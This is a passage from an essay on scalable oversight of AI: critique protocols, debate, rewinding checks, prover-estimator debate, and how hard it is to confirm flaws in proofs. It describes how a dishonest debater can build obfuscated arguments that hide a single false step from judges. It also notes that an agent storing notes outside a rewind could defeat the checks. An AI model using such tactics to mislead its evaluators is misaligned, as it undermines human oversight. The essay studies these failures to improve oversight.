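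Guan and colleagues built a more efficient method for robust computations. One of their motivating examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. Suppose its conclusion combines 10,000 small judgements of the kind a legal expert could make, and would survive errors in up to 10% of them. The protocol then runs roughly as follows:

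1. The model fixes a record of the answer it claims the expert would give to each of the 10,000 questions, along with every step from those answers to the conclusion.
2. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the conclusion. No human judgement enters at this stage, so standard proof methods apply.
3. The evaluator picks some of the questions at random and compares the recorded answers with the expert's real ones.
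4. Whenever the evaluator wants to read part of the record, they first restore the model to a saved copy of its state from the moment it fixed the record. Its reply then cannot depend on what else the evaluator has asked.

If the conclusion is wrong but follows from the record, more than 10% of the recorded answers must be wrong. In general, if the computation tolerates errors in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the chance that $t$ random checks miss all the false ones is at most

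$$(1 - \varepsilon)^t.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 18 checks, this is about 15%. The same 18 checks would be enough if there were ten million judgements instead of 10,000. When other ways of cheating are included, a false conclusion passes one run of the protocol at most a third of the time, and all of ten runs at most once in about 59,000 attempts.

These guarantees fail if the model can store information somewhere that the evaluator does not restore. For example, an AI agent that can write to an outside file could leave itself notes about earlier questions.

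Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of a person. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The checker typically consulted the classifier between 74 and 80 times, regardless of how many guesses went into the vote. The prover took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly. The researchers had selected images for which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that for a plain majority vote the checker could have sampled a similar number of guesses without using the prover. The test shows that the protocol runs and needs few queries, but leaves open whether the tasks people want to supervise are robust. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends the method to computations that keep growing, where the checker has to keep its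 choice of samples hidden as new answers arrive.

Assuming robustness is a serious limitation for critique-based oversight because it excludes conclusions that one overlooked flaw can overturn, and critiques are most valuable for those conclusions. For example, whether a program is secure can depend on a single line. If one line in 10,000 is vulnerable, checking 18 random lines will find it less than 0.2% of the time, whereas a good critic can point to it.

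The protocol also checks the model's work against what people would say, and people may be wrong. If legal experts misread every passage that involves an unfamiliar accounting trick, a model that reproduces their mistake will pass all the checks. Rewinding can let people apply their judgement to a large task with much less effort, but it doesn't raise the ceiling on each individual judgement.

### Whether worst-case problems are the right comparison

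Complexity classes usually measure a problem by its hardest cases. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is the right way to think about advanced AI. Computer scientists widely believe that a standard computer, or at most a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical device. If so, an AI system, which is a physical device, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may appear to solve such a problem, but it has probably learned regularities in the proteins found in nature. Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage over people will come mostly from learned facts like these.

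The limits on worst-case problem-solving may be less settled than they seemed. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the hardest satisfiability problems take exponential time. Even if the results hold up, they would not by themselves show that P equals NP, because less than exponential time can still be far more than polynomial time.

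Lechner and colleagues have a second objection, which doesn't depend on what AI systems can compute. By the PSPACE theorem, the honest side has a winning strategy, but training still has to find it. They illustrate this with a toy debate about one yes-or-no question. The proposing model can use a good argument, which leads the evaluator to the truth whatever the opponent replies, or a bad argument, after which the evaluator accepts whatever the opponent says. If the opponent always agrees with the proposer, a wrong answer backed by the bad argument wins every round, so the proposer has no incentive to try anything else.

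An opponent that always agrees is optimal if the goal is to minimise losses against the best possible proposer, since that proposer would win every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the losses the opponent could have prevented. A critic trained by trial and error would probably also learn that objecting helps it win, so the example is more a warning about how researchers state the goal than a prediction about real systems. Yet in another constructed case, even debaters with the improved goal can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate are wrong at most once.

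Their result about unreliable evaluators is more directly relevant to the ceiling. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes while learning from a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator instead gives $k$ wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes on some problems grows in proportion to $k \times d$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the right answers apart from $k$ errors, the total is only $k$ plus a term that grows more slowly. Debaters are worse off because they never see the right answer, only the evaluator's verdict on an argument about it. Dismissing sound critiques that the evaluator cannot confirm produces wrong verdicts, and each one could lead to several mistakes during training.

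If AI systems owe most of their advantage to learned facts, the length of a proof is often not the main obstacle to confirming a flaw. A critic might rely only on patterns learned from thousands of known structures when it objects that a newly designed protein will not fold into the shape the policy predicts. If it has no derivation to offer, even unlimited reading time would not help an evaluator judge the objection, but a laboratory could test it by making the protein.

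## How this differs from the obfuscated arguments problem

The ceiling concerns flaws that a critic can state but an evaluator cannot confirm. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which researchers encountered and named while testing debate, a person could easily confirm the flaw if it were pointed out, but neither debater can find it. The two are easy to confuse because in both a false answer survives when nobody confirms a flaw, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

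### A test of debate with people

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described tests in which people served as both debaters and judges. Debaters argued for opposite answers to physics questions, and judges who knew less physics decided between them. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so the researchers began screening candidates. A judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right, and at least one easy physics question wrong so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

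Dishonest debaters dodged questions and made ambiguous statements whose meaning they could change later. In response, the researchers required debaters to list their claims, one of which went forward to the next round. They also required a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate to answer when an opponent asked what a statement meant. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, although both knew the conclusion was false.

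The method is to support the false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong, and then to support that claim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano show how it works in formal logic. Suppose $F$ is false. The dishonest debater picks some uncertain statement $A$ and claims

$$A \quad \text{and} \quad A \Rightarrow F,$$

where $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". If both claims were true, $F$ would follow, so one of them must be wrong. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, but the honest debater doesn't know which. To defend $A$, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement $B$ and claims

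$$B \Rightarrow A \quad \text{and} \quad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

Splitting $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the false one.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. An expert who reached an answer through intuition and shortcuts has to justify each shortcut to the judge, which makes the argument long and gives it many places where a single error would ruin it. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any basic claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

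Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say it is probably sound and another say it must contain an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They give examples but no success rates, and Barnes said in the comments on their post that they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. The tests are decent evidence that the tactic exists, but they don't show how often it would beat a skilled opponent.

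### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor such numbers. Showing that factors exist is much easier. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It actually leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, though the calculation does not reveal that they are 7 and 13. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

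In Barnes and Christiano's example, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater says yes, because a reliable test shows it, and supports the test with two claims:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as having factors.

The dishonest debater says no, and picks a number $X$ such that a factor seems about as likely to lie below it as above it. This argument also has two claims:

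1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If the debater could always choose a side that contains a factor, repeating the choice would eventually find the factor. The smaller prime has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 correct choices would be enough to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest argument contains an error somewhere.

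If someone named a factor, the judge could confirm it with one long division. The flaw is in $V$, the set of flaws the evaluator can confirm, but not in $K$, the set the critic can state.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. They expect this distinction to be harder to draw in practical cases, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

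### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

With unlimited computing power, the honest debater could always find the faulty step, which is why debate can in theory answer any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can only run polynomial-time programs, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur).

A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if a powerful prover, Merlin, can convince a limited checker, Arthur, with one message of polynomial length. Arthur must check the message in polynomial time, but he may use random numbers. If the true answer is yes, some message makes him accept with probability at least 2/3. If the true answer is no, he accepts any message with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the check makes both kinds of error as rare as we like. MA is essentially NP with a randomized checker, so the evidence must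 still be short.

A reader suggested that each debater write out a complete argument and let the other quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments that the debaters have time to write out. The original hope was to explore only a small part of a much larger argument. If the debaters cannot tell which part to explore, the judge can trust the argument only if a random search would expose a problem. This requires an argument that is either small or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

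*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) formalizes the approach in which a debater writes out the complete argument. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other points to one that is wrong, and a person checks that step. The person has very little to do, but the debaters have to produce and read the whole argument.

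### Obfuscation and the ceiling compared

The table separates what the critic can do from what the evaluator can do.

| | **Evaluator could confirm the flaw if shown it** | **Evaluator could not confirm it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic can locate the flaw** | A critique works, as with the path check that lets `/safedir_private` through | The verifiable-flaw ceiling, as with a drug whose harm appears after thirty years |
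| **Critic cannot locate the flaw** | An obfuscated argument, such as the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors | Both problems, as when a long string theory proof contains an error that no model can find and the evaluator could not judge |

A critic may miss a flaw because it knows too little, even when the argument isn't obfuscated. In an obfuscated argument, the critic knows that the conclusion is false, but its opponent has chosen steps that make this knowledge useless for finding the error. A better critic may not help for long if the policy improves at the same rate and uses its new abilities to build arguments that are harder to critique.

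Giving the critic unlimited computing power would remove obfuscation without raising the ceiling on a single critique. The critic could factor RSA-2048 immediately, and no argument could hide an error from it. But the evaluator would be no better at confirming the critic's claims. If the critic worked out exactly how a drug damages the body over thirty years, the evaluator would still have to take its word for it.

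Suppose instead that the critic has only its ordinary abilities, but the evaluator can confirm any specific flaw that somebody states. The evaluator could confirm the harm from the drug as soon as the critic described it, so there would be no ceiling. But the critic still couldn't say where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. It could say only that one of the dishonest debater's claims is wrong, which isn't a specific flaw. With enough time, the evaluator could check every step of a short argument, but an argument with $2^{100}$ steps would be too long to check this way.

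### How breaking a flaw into steps can hide it

The two problems are distinct, but trying to overcome the verifiable-flaw ceiling can create the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a critic objects that a planned footbridge will sway dangerously because its deck will behave like an aircraft wing in a moderate wind. An engineer might confirm this in an hour, but a layperson lacks the concepts to do so, and for them the flaw lies above the ceiling. The obvious remedy is to break the objection into steps that a layperson can check, from what air pressure is to the forces on each part of the deck.

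That version might have 500 steps. Even if each has only a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the chance that all 500 are correct is about 61%. The critic may have learned to recognise dangerous decks from thousands of examples, without reasoning through these steps, so it may be unable to tell which are wrong. The policy can also reply with its own 500 steps concluding that the bridge is safe. The layperson now has two long arguments to compare, and nearly every step they check in either one will be correct.

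Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. The expert's concepts make the argument short, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than proof. Barnes adds that debate probably does not work very well for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

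*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) puts this in terms of the amount of computation needed. Suppose the policy reaches a conclusion in 10,000 steps that people cannot judge, and each of these expands into 10,000 steps that they can. Writing everything out takes 100 million steps. If the critic can tell which step to dispute, it can expand only that one, which takes 20,000 steps in all. But the policy can choose subproblems that neither model can solve, and answer them so that exactly one answer is wrong. The critic then cannot tell which step to dispute and has to expand all of them.

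The post also considers the objection that some of a model's reasoning may not break down into steps that humans can judge at all. It argues that human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and that under a widely held assumption about computers, one can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, a checkable version of the model's reasoning always exists, though it may be far too long to produce.

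The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. If the steps follow the critic's own way of thinking about the subject, the critic may spot a wrong step quickly, just as a mathematician can often tell that a proposed lemma is false before finding the error in its proof. The evaluator then needs some reason to believe that the critic can recognize wrong steps this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the faulty step. One model, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The protocol runs as follows:

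1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The rules draw an answer at random using this probability, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The rules compare these probabilities with the one the estimator gave earlier for the whole claim. The prover has to say whether that earlier figure was too high, too low or about right.
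5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from there.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare that judgement with the estimator's probability.

Let $p$ be the estimator's earlier probability, and $v$ the value that its new probabilities imply. Let $s$ be 1 if the prover said "too low", $-1$ if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The prover's average reward for the round is proportional to

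$$s(v - p),$$

and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator first said 0.3 and its new probabilities imply 0.8, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.5, multiplied by a weight for the round. A prover that said "too high" loses the same amount. The weights increase from round to round, so that an estimator caught late loses more than it could have gained earlier.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the estimator can assign a 50% chance to there being no factor below $X$, and a 0% chance to there being none above $X$ if there is none below. Either of the prover's claims could be true on its own, but the estimator gives no chance to both being true. To gain from its argument, the prover has to pick one of the claims and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It cannot do so reliably without knowing where the factors are, so its dishonest argument earns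 almost nothing on average. The prover therefore loses if neither side can find the error, whereas in ordinary debate the critic would lose.

The guarantee has two parts. First, an honest prover earns a positive reward against any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is *stable*, a condition explained below. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to zero on questions the prover answers wrongly. If the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

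The second half shows that a suitable estimator exists, but doesn't show that training will find it. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. The estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Twenty subclaims have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

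Stability limits how far small errors can add up. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim lead to an error of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ in the whole claim. For example, suppose an honest prover has a correct proof of 100 steps, all of them essential. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. The estimator is completely wrong about the proof but only 1% off on each step, so $\rho$ is 100 and the prover has no large error to point to.

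According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. A correct but unstable argument may fail to win, while a dishonest argument earns little reward whether or not it is stable. They show that a prover can make an argument stable by gathering enough independent evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so safety then depends on establishing independence in some other way. If several pieces of evidence share the same error, the vote can support a false conclusion.

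### How much the protocol resolves

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

Her main objection was that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. The aim there had been to tell certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones. It was always possible to avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this throws away the honest arguments too. She read the stability condition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. (A proof in the paper's appendix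 allows errors to grow, at the cost of more debates.)

Irving agreed with her assessment. He said that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more tests with people and for datasets designed to produce obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, questioned whether the result was so minor. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments can make debate less useful without making it less safe, and that those people should change their minds significantly.

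Much of this disagreement reflects people's prior beliefs. Barnes left open the practical question of how often important conclusions have stable arguments. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought that her recipe for obfuscating arbitrary claims might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. But she mentioned translation learned without any paired examples as a case where a model might know something but have no compact, stable argument for it.

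Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is much stronger, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. Developers therefore cannot rely on the guarantee when a weak, trusted critic supervises a more capable policy.

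### A successor with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the critic objects that the conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

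In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random finds an error about 26% of the time, and checking ten does so about 95% of the time. If the prover says only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The critic can object to the 50-paper argument without knowing whether any paper is wrong.

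The measure of delicacy, *fractional block sensitivity*, turns out to be equivalent to the stability parameter $\rho$. It is about 4 when two-thirds of the subclaims support a majority vote, and $n$ when all of $n$ subclaims have to be true. If the prover's answer is wrong and the debate has $d$ rounds, the critic catches it with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the error, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose it. If each claim split into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging up to 970,299 subclaims.

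This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate's holds only on average. Each side also does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. But the protocol handles the same class of problems as before. The dishonest RSA-2048 argument has only two subclaims in each round, so $\rho$ is 2, but it takes about 1,024 rounds to reach a single number, and running $2^{1024}$ debates is infeasible.

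Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only obtain human judgements and not examine how people reach them. On any argument with sensitivity $\rho$ at every step, such a protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to $\rho^d$. They leave open whether a critic could improve on this by using its own ability to solve the same problems as the prover. Barnes had hoped for something similar, a protocol that detects when the debaters could spot a flaw if there were one.

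Both protocols treat the person's verdict on the last subclaim as correct. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, asked what would happen if people were systematically biased, for instance by always rating unwelcome claims as improbable. Irving called this a big issue. He explained that debate speeds up a huge evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full, and if their judgements are biased, the full evaluation may be wrong too. His example was using AI systems to do safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new schemes. If a critic traced the failure of such a scheme to one unwelcome subclaim, a judge with that bias could still reject the subclaim.

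## How time, tools and expertise decide whether a flaw can be confirmed

Two evaluators of the same output can have different sets $V$ of flaws they can confirm. A programmer with a computer can confirm in a minute that the path check lets `/safedir_private` through, but someone who has never programmed and has only a printout cannot, and an extra hour would probably not help. Whether a flaw is confirmable therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the flaw. $V(e, t)$ denotes the set of flaws that evaluator $e$, with their own tools and training, can confirm in time $t$.

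### Six flaws, from a glance to decades

Some flaws take seconds to confirm. Sandra Grinschgl, who studies human-technology interaction, noticed that the bars on a chart in a psychology paper on AI use did not match their labels in length. Anyone who can read a chart can confirm this, so more time, a ruler or statistical training would add almost nothing. They also would not show whether the underlying data were sound. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the journal retracted the paper after its only author refused to share the data with the editors.

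Other flaws need a calculation. Under the Jacobian conjecture, if a function built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant (a measure of how it stretches space) that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse it. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's AI model. A reader can confirm such a counterexample by working out the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function can't be reversed. Software does the arithmetic quickly, but a reader working by hand might need days, and one who doesn't know what a determinant is would need some training first. The calculation doesn't explain why the conjecture fails, though. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thought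 the counterexample revealed almost nothing beyond itself.

Sometimes people can confirm a flaw only if they have the right documents. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A mathematician who had the old papers could confirm that Weil's claim was wrong. More time to think would not have helped someone without them, and even a reader who has them needs enough training to see that an old theorem answers the question.

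Looking something up can also show that a reported flaw isn't real. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced that August. One assessment had included an apparent error, which was resolved when someone checked the typeset source. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a line over a symbol.

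A specialist can probably confirm the next kind of flaw in hours. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and a day later it withdrew three because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A patient reader with school algebra might confirm that a sign is wrong, but would need training in the field to see that the argument fails because of it. A proof checker such as Lean could do much of this work by checking every step, but somebody must first translate the manuscript into Lean's programming language.

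Some flaws occupy a few specialists for months. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and by December he had publicly acknowledged a gap that came up during review. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a step was missing or just explained too briefly, and learning enough to judge would have taken them years. Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair the gap. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* describes how Anthropic's Claude turned the repaired argument into about 13 million lines of Lean in 2026. A team translating the 1993 version would presumably have got stuck at the gap, but they could not have known from that whether the step was false, or true but still unproved.

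Nobody today could confirm the harm from Leike's hypothetical slow-acting drug. The harm would be clear after thirty years, but even someone who had studied pharmacology for that long might not be able to confirm it sooner. A blood test that predicted the harm would shorten the wait, but only if people had already established that the test works, which could take decades of patient records.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

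The *abc* conjecture is, roughly, that when three whole numbers with no common factor satisfy $a + b = c$, $c$ is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof, based on a theory he had developed alone over about twenty years.

Other mathematicians struggled to read the proof. According to *Latest on abc*, a blog post about the papers, readers have to get through nearly 500 pages to reach the crucial inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The corollary depends on a theorem whose statement fills five and a half pages and whose proof essentially says that everything follows from the definitions and the references. The post's non-expert author observed that the few people who claimed to understand the proof had had little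 success explaining it to others.

In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two prominent German mathematicians, described what they considered an unfixable gap in Mochizuki's proof. They went to Japan to discuss it with him. He replied that they were treating different objects as the same, and the three could not agree, as Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* recounts. In 2021 the proof appeared in a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki.

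This was an unusually good critique. Highly qualified critics named a specific problem, published their reasons, and argued the point with the author in person. But to confirm the problem independently, a number theorist still had to learn the theory first, so most people had to judge the people involved instead. When the journal announced in 2020 that it would publish the proof, Scholze said his judgement had not changed. Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent considerable effort over several years trying to verify the proof, said community opinion had barely changed since 2018. A later *Latest on abc* post collects both remarks.

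*Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) adds a third position to the dispute, arguing that Scholze and Stix recognised a real problem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The proof compares many versions of a mathematical structure. Joshi says that Mochizuki failed to establish that many versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to argue that they cannot. An evaluator could therefore accept that the proof has a gap and still reject the critics' account of it.

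The dispute remained unresolved in 2026. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes a stalemate, with most of the field considering the conjecture open and hardly any experts willing to comment. The mathematician Benjamin Collas is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together on the wider subject. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) reports that his group has begun translating the theory into Lean, starting with the disputed step. The code is still skeletal and not ready for release. He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate the theory, because he considers the theory's logic rather simple.

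Lean could more easily settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favor than against him. A complete Lean proof of the *abc* conjecture would vindicate the result, since the conjecture is short enough for number theorists to check that the code states it correctly. A failed translation would prove much less, because Mochizuki's supporters could call it unfinished. If outsiders translated the proof and found that the step fails, he could object, as he did in 2018, that they had confused objects he keeps distinct.

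### What people have checked in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release covered 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Confirming the rest depends largely on specialists reading the manuscripts.

OpenAI made many of the early corrections itself, withdrawing three manuscripts and revising 14 others to repair proofs and correct statements. Accounts differ on who noticed the problems. The company credited an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

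Independent checking has been patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has not confirmed each result, but his informed estimate is that most will be correct or fixable and that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups for reusable ideas and explicitly did not certify the proofs.

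*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI checking tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints, though it does not specify whether these preprints belong to the October release. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions survived revision. These flaws were outside $U$ for the internal reviewers but inside $V$ for the experts.

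With a Lean proof, people only have to check whether the code states the result they care about. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorem statements by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 translations, which the researchers fixed after reviewing the findings. A proof checker would not have caught these mistakes, because it only checks the proof against the statement it is given. Comparing a statement with its translation is still far less work than reading the whole proof, so Lean can greatly shorten a check that would otherwise take a specialist months.

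### A flaw with no single location

OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, consisted of a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but one different from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

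This flaw lies in treating the code as a check on the paper when their arguments take different routes. Every line of both may be valid, so nobody can point to a single line that contains the flaw. A few differences would not establish it either, since any translation into Lean changes some details. An evaluator has to follow both arguments far enough to see that they take different routes. More time helps with this, but dividing the work does not help much, because ten readers who each took a tenth of both documents might all find nothing wrong.

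By contrast, Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, found 11 defects that affected a published proof and gave exact counterexamples to several of its bounds and reconstruction steps. An evaluator can rerun one of these checks without understanding the others, so each located defect adds only one more item to check. A mismatch between two whole arguments is harder to split into separate checks.

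The flaw in unintelligible writing also has no single location. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. He could confirm at once that he did not understand it, but it is much harder to establish whether the fault lay in the writing or in what he had yet to learn. Mochizuki's supporters and critics have argued over the same question for years.

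### Flaws that cost too much to confirm

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 confirmed critiques to train a policy, and an evaluator works 1,800 hours a year. If confirming a critique takes one minute, one evaluator can finish in just over a month. If it takes 50 minutes, about as long as contractors in the CriticGPT study took to write a critique, one evaluator would need between four and five years, so a team could manage it. If it takes a specialist a month, the job requires more than 800 years of work.

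The last kind of flaw can be confirmed in principle but is useless as a training signal at that scale. An evaluator with 50 minutes will reject or skip a critique that takes a month to check, just as they would if nobody could ever confirm it, so the policy gets the same reward in both cases. The ceiling for training is therefore $V(e, t)$, where $t$ is the evaluator time the developer can pay for. It may be much lower than the ceiling for the best experts working without a deadline.

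Accurate labels for errors in long arguments are expensive and slow to produce, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). As a result, most oversight experiments have measured whether judges correctly accept or reject an answer, and few have checked whether they identified the actual flaw.

The same imbalance affects the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI estimated that an average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically need months or years of expert review. Even if a specialist needed only a month for each manuscript, reading all of them would take about 60 years of work.

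A month of specialist time can still be worth paying for when a single decision depends on it, such as whether to publish a proof or release a drug. Checking can also become easier. Referees at *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it as a whole. This led Hales to look for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Such tools are now improving quickly. The company AxiomMath has translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of more than 7,600 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into Lean. Researchers can build on that translation when they check new work, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

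### Whether any flaw is beyond all human confirmation

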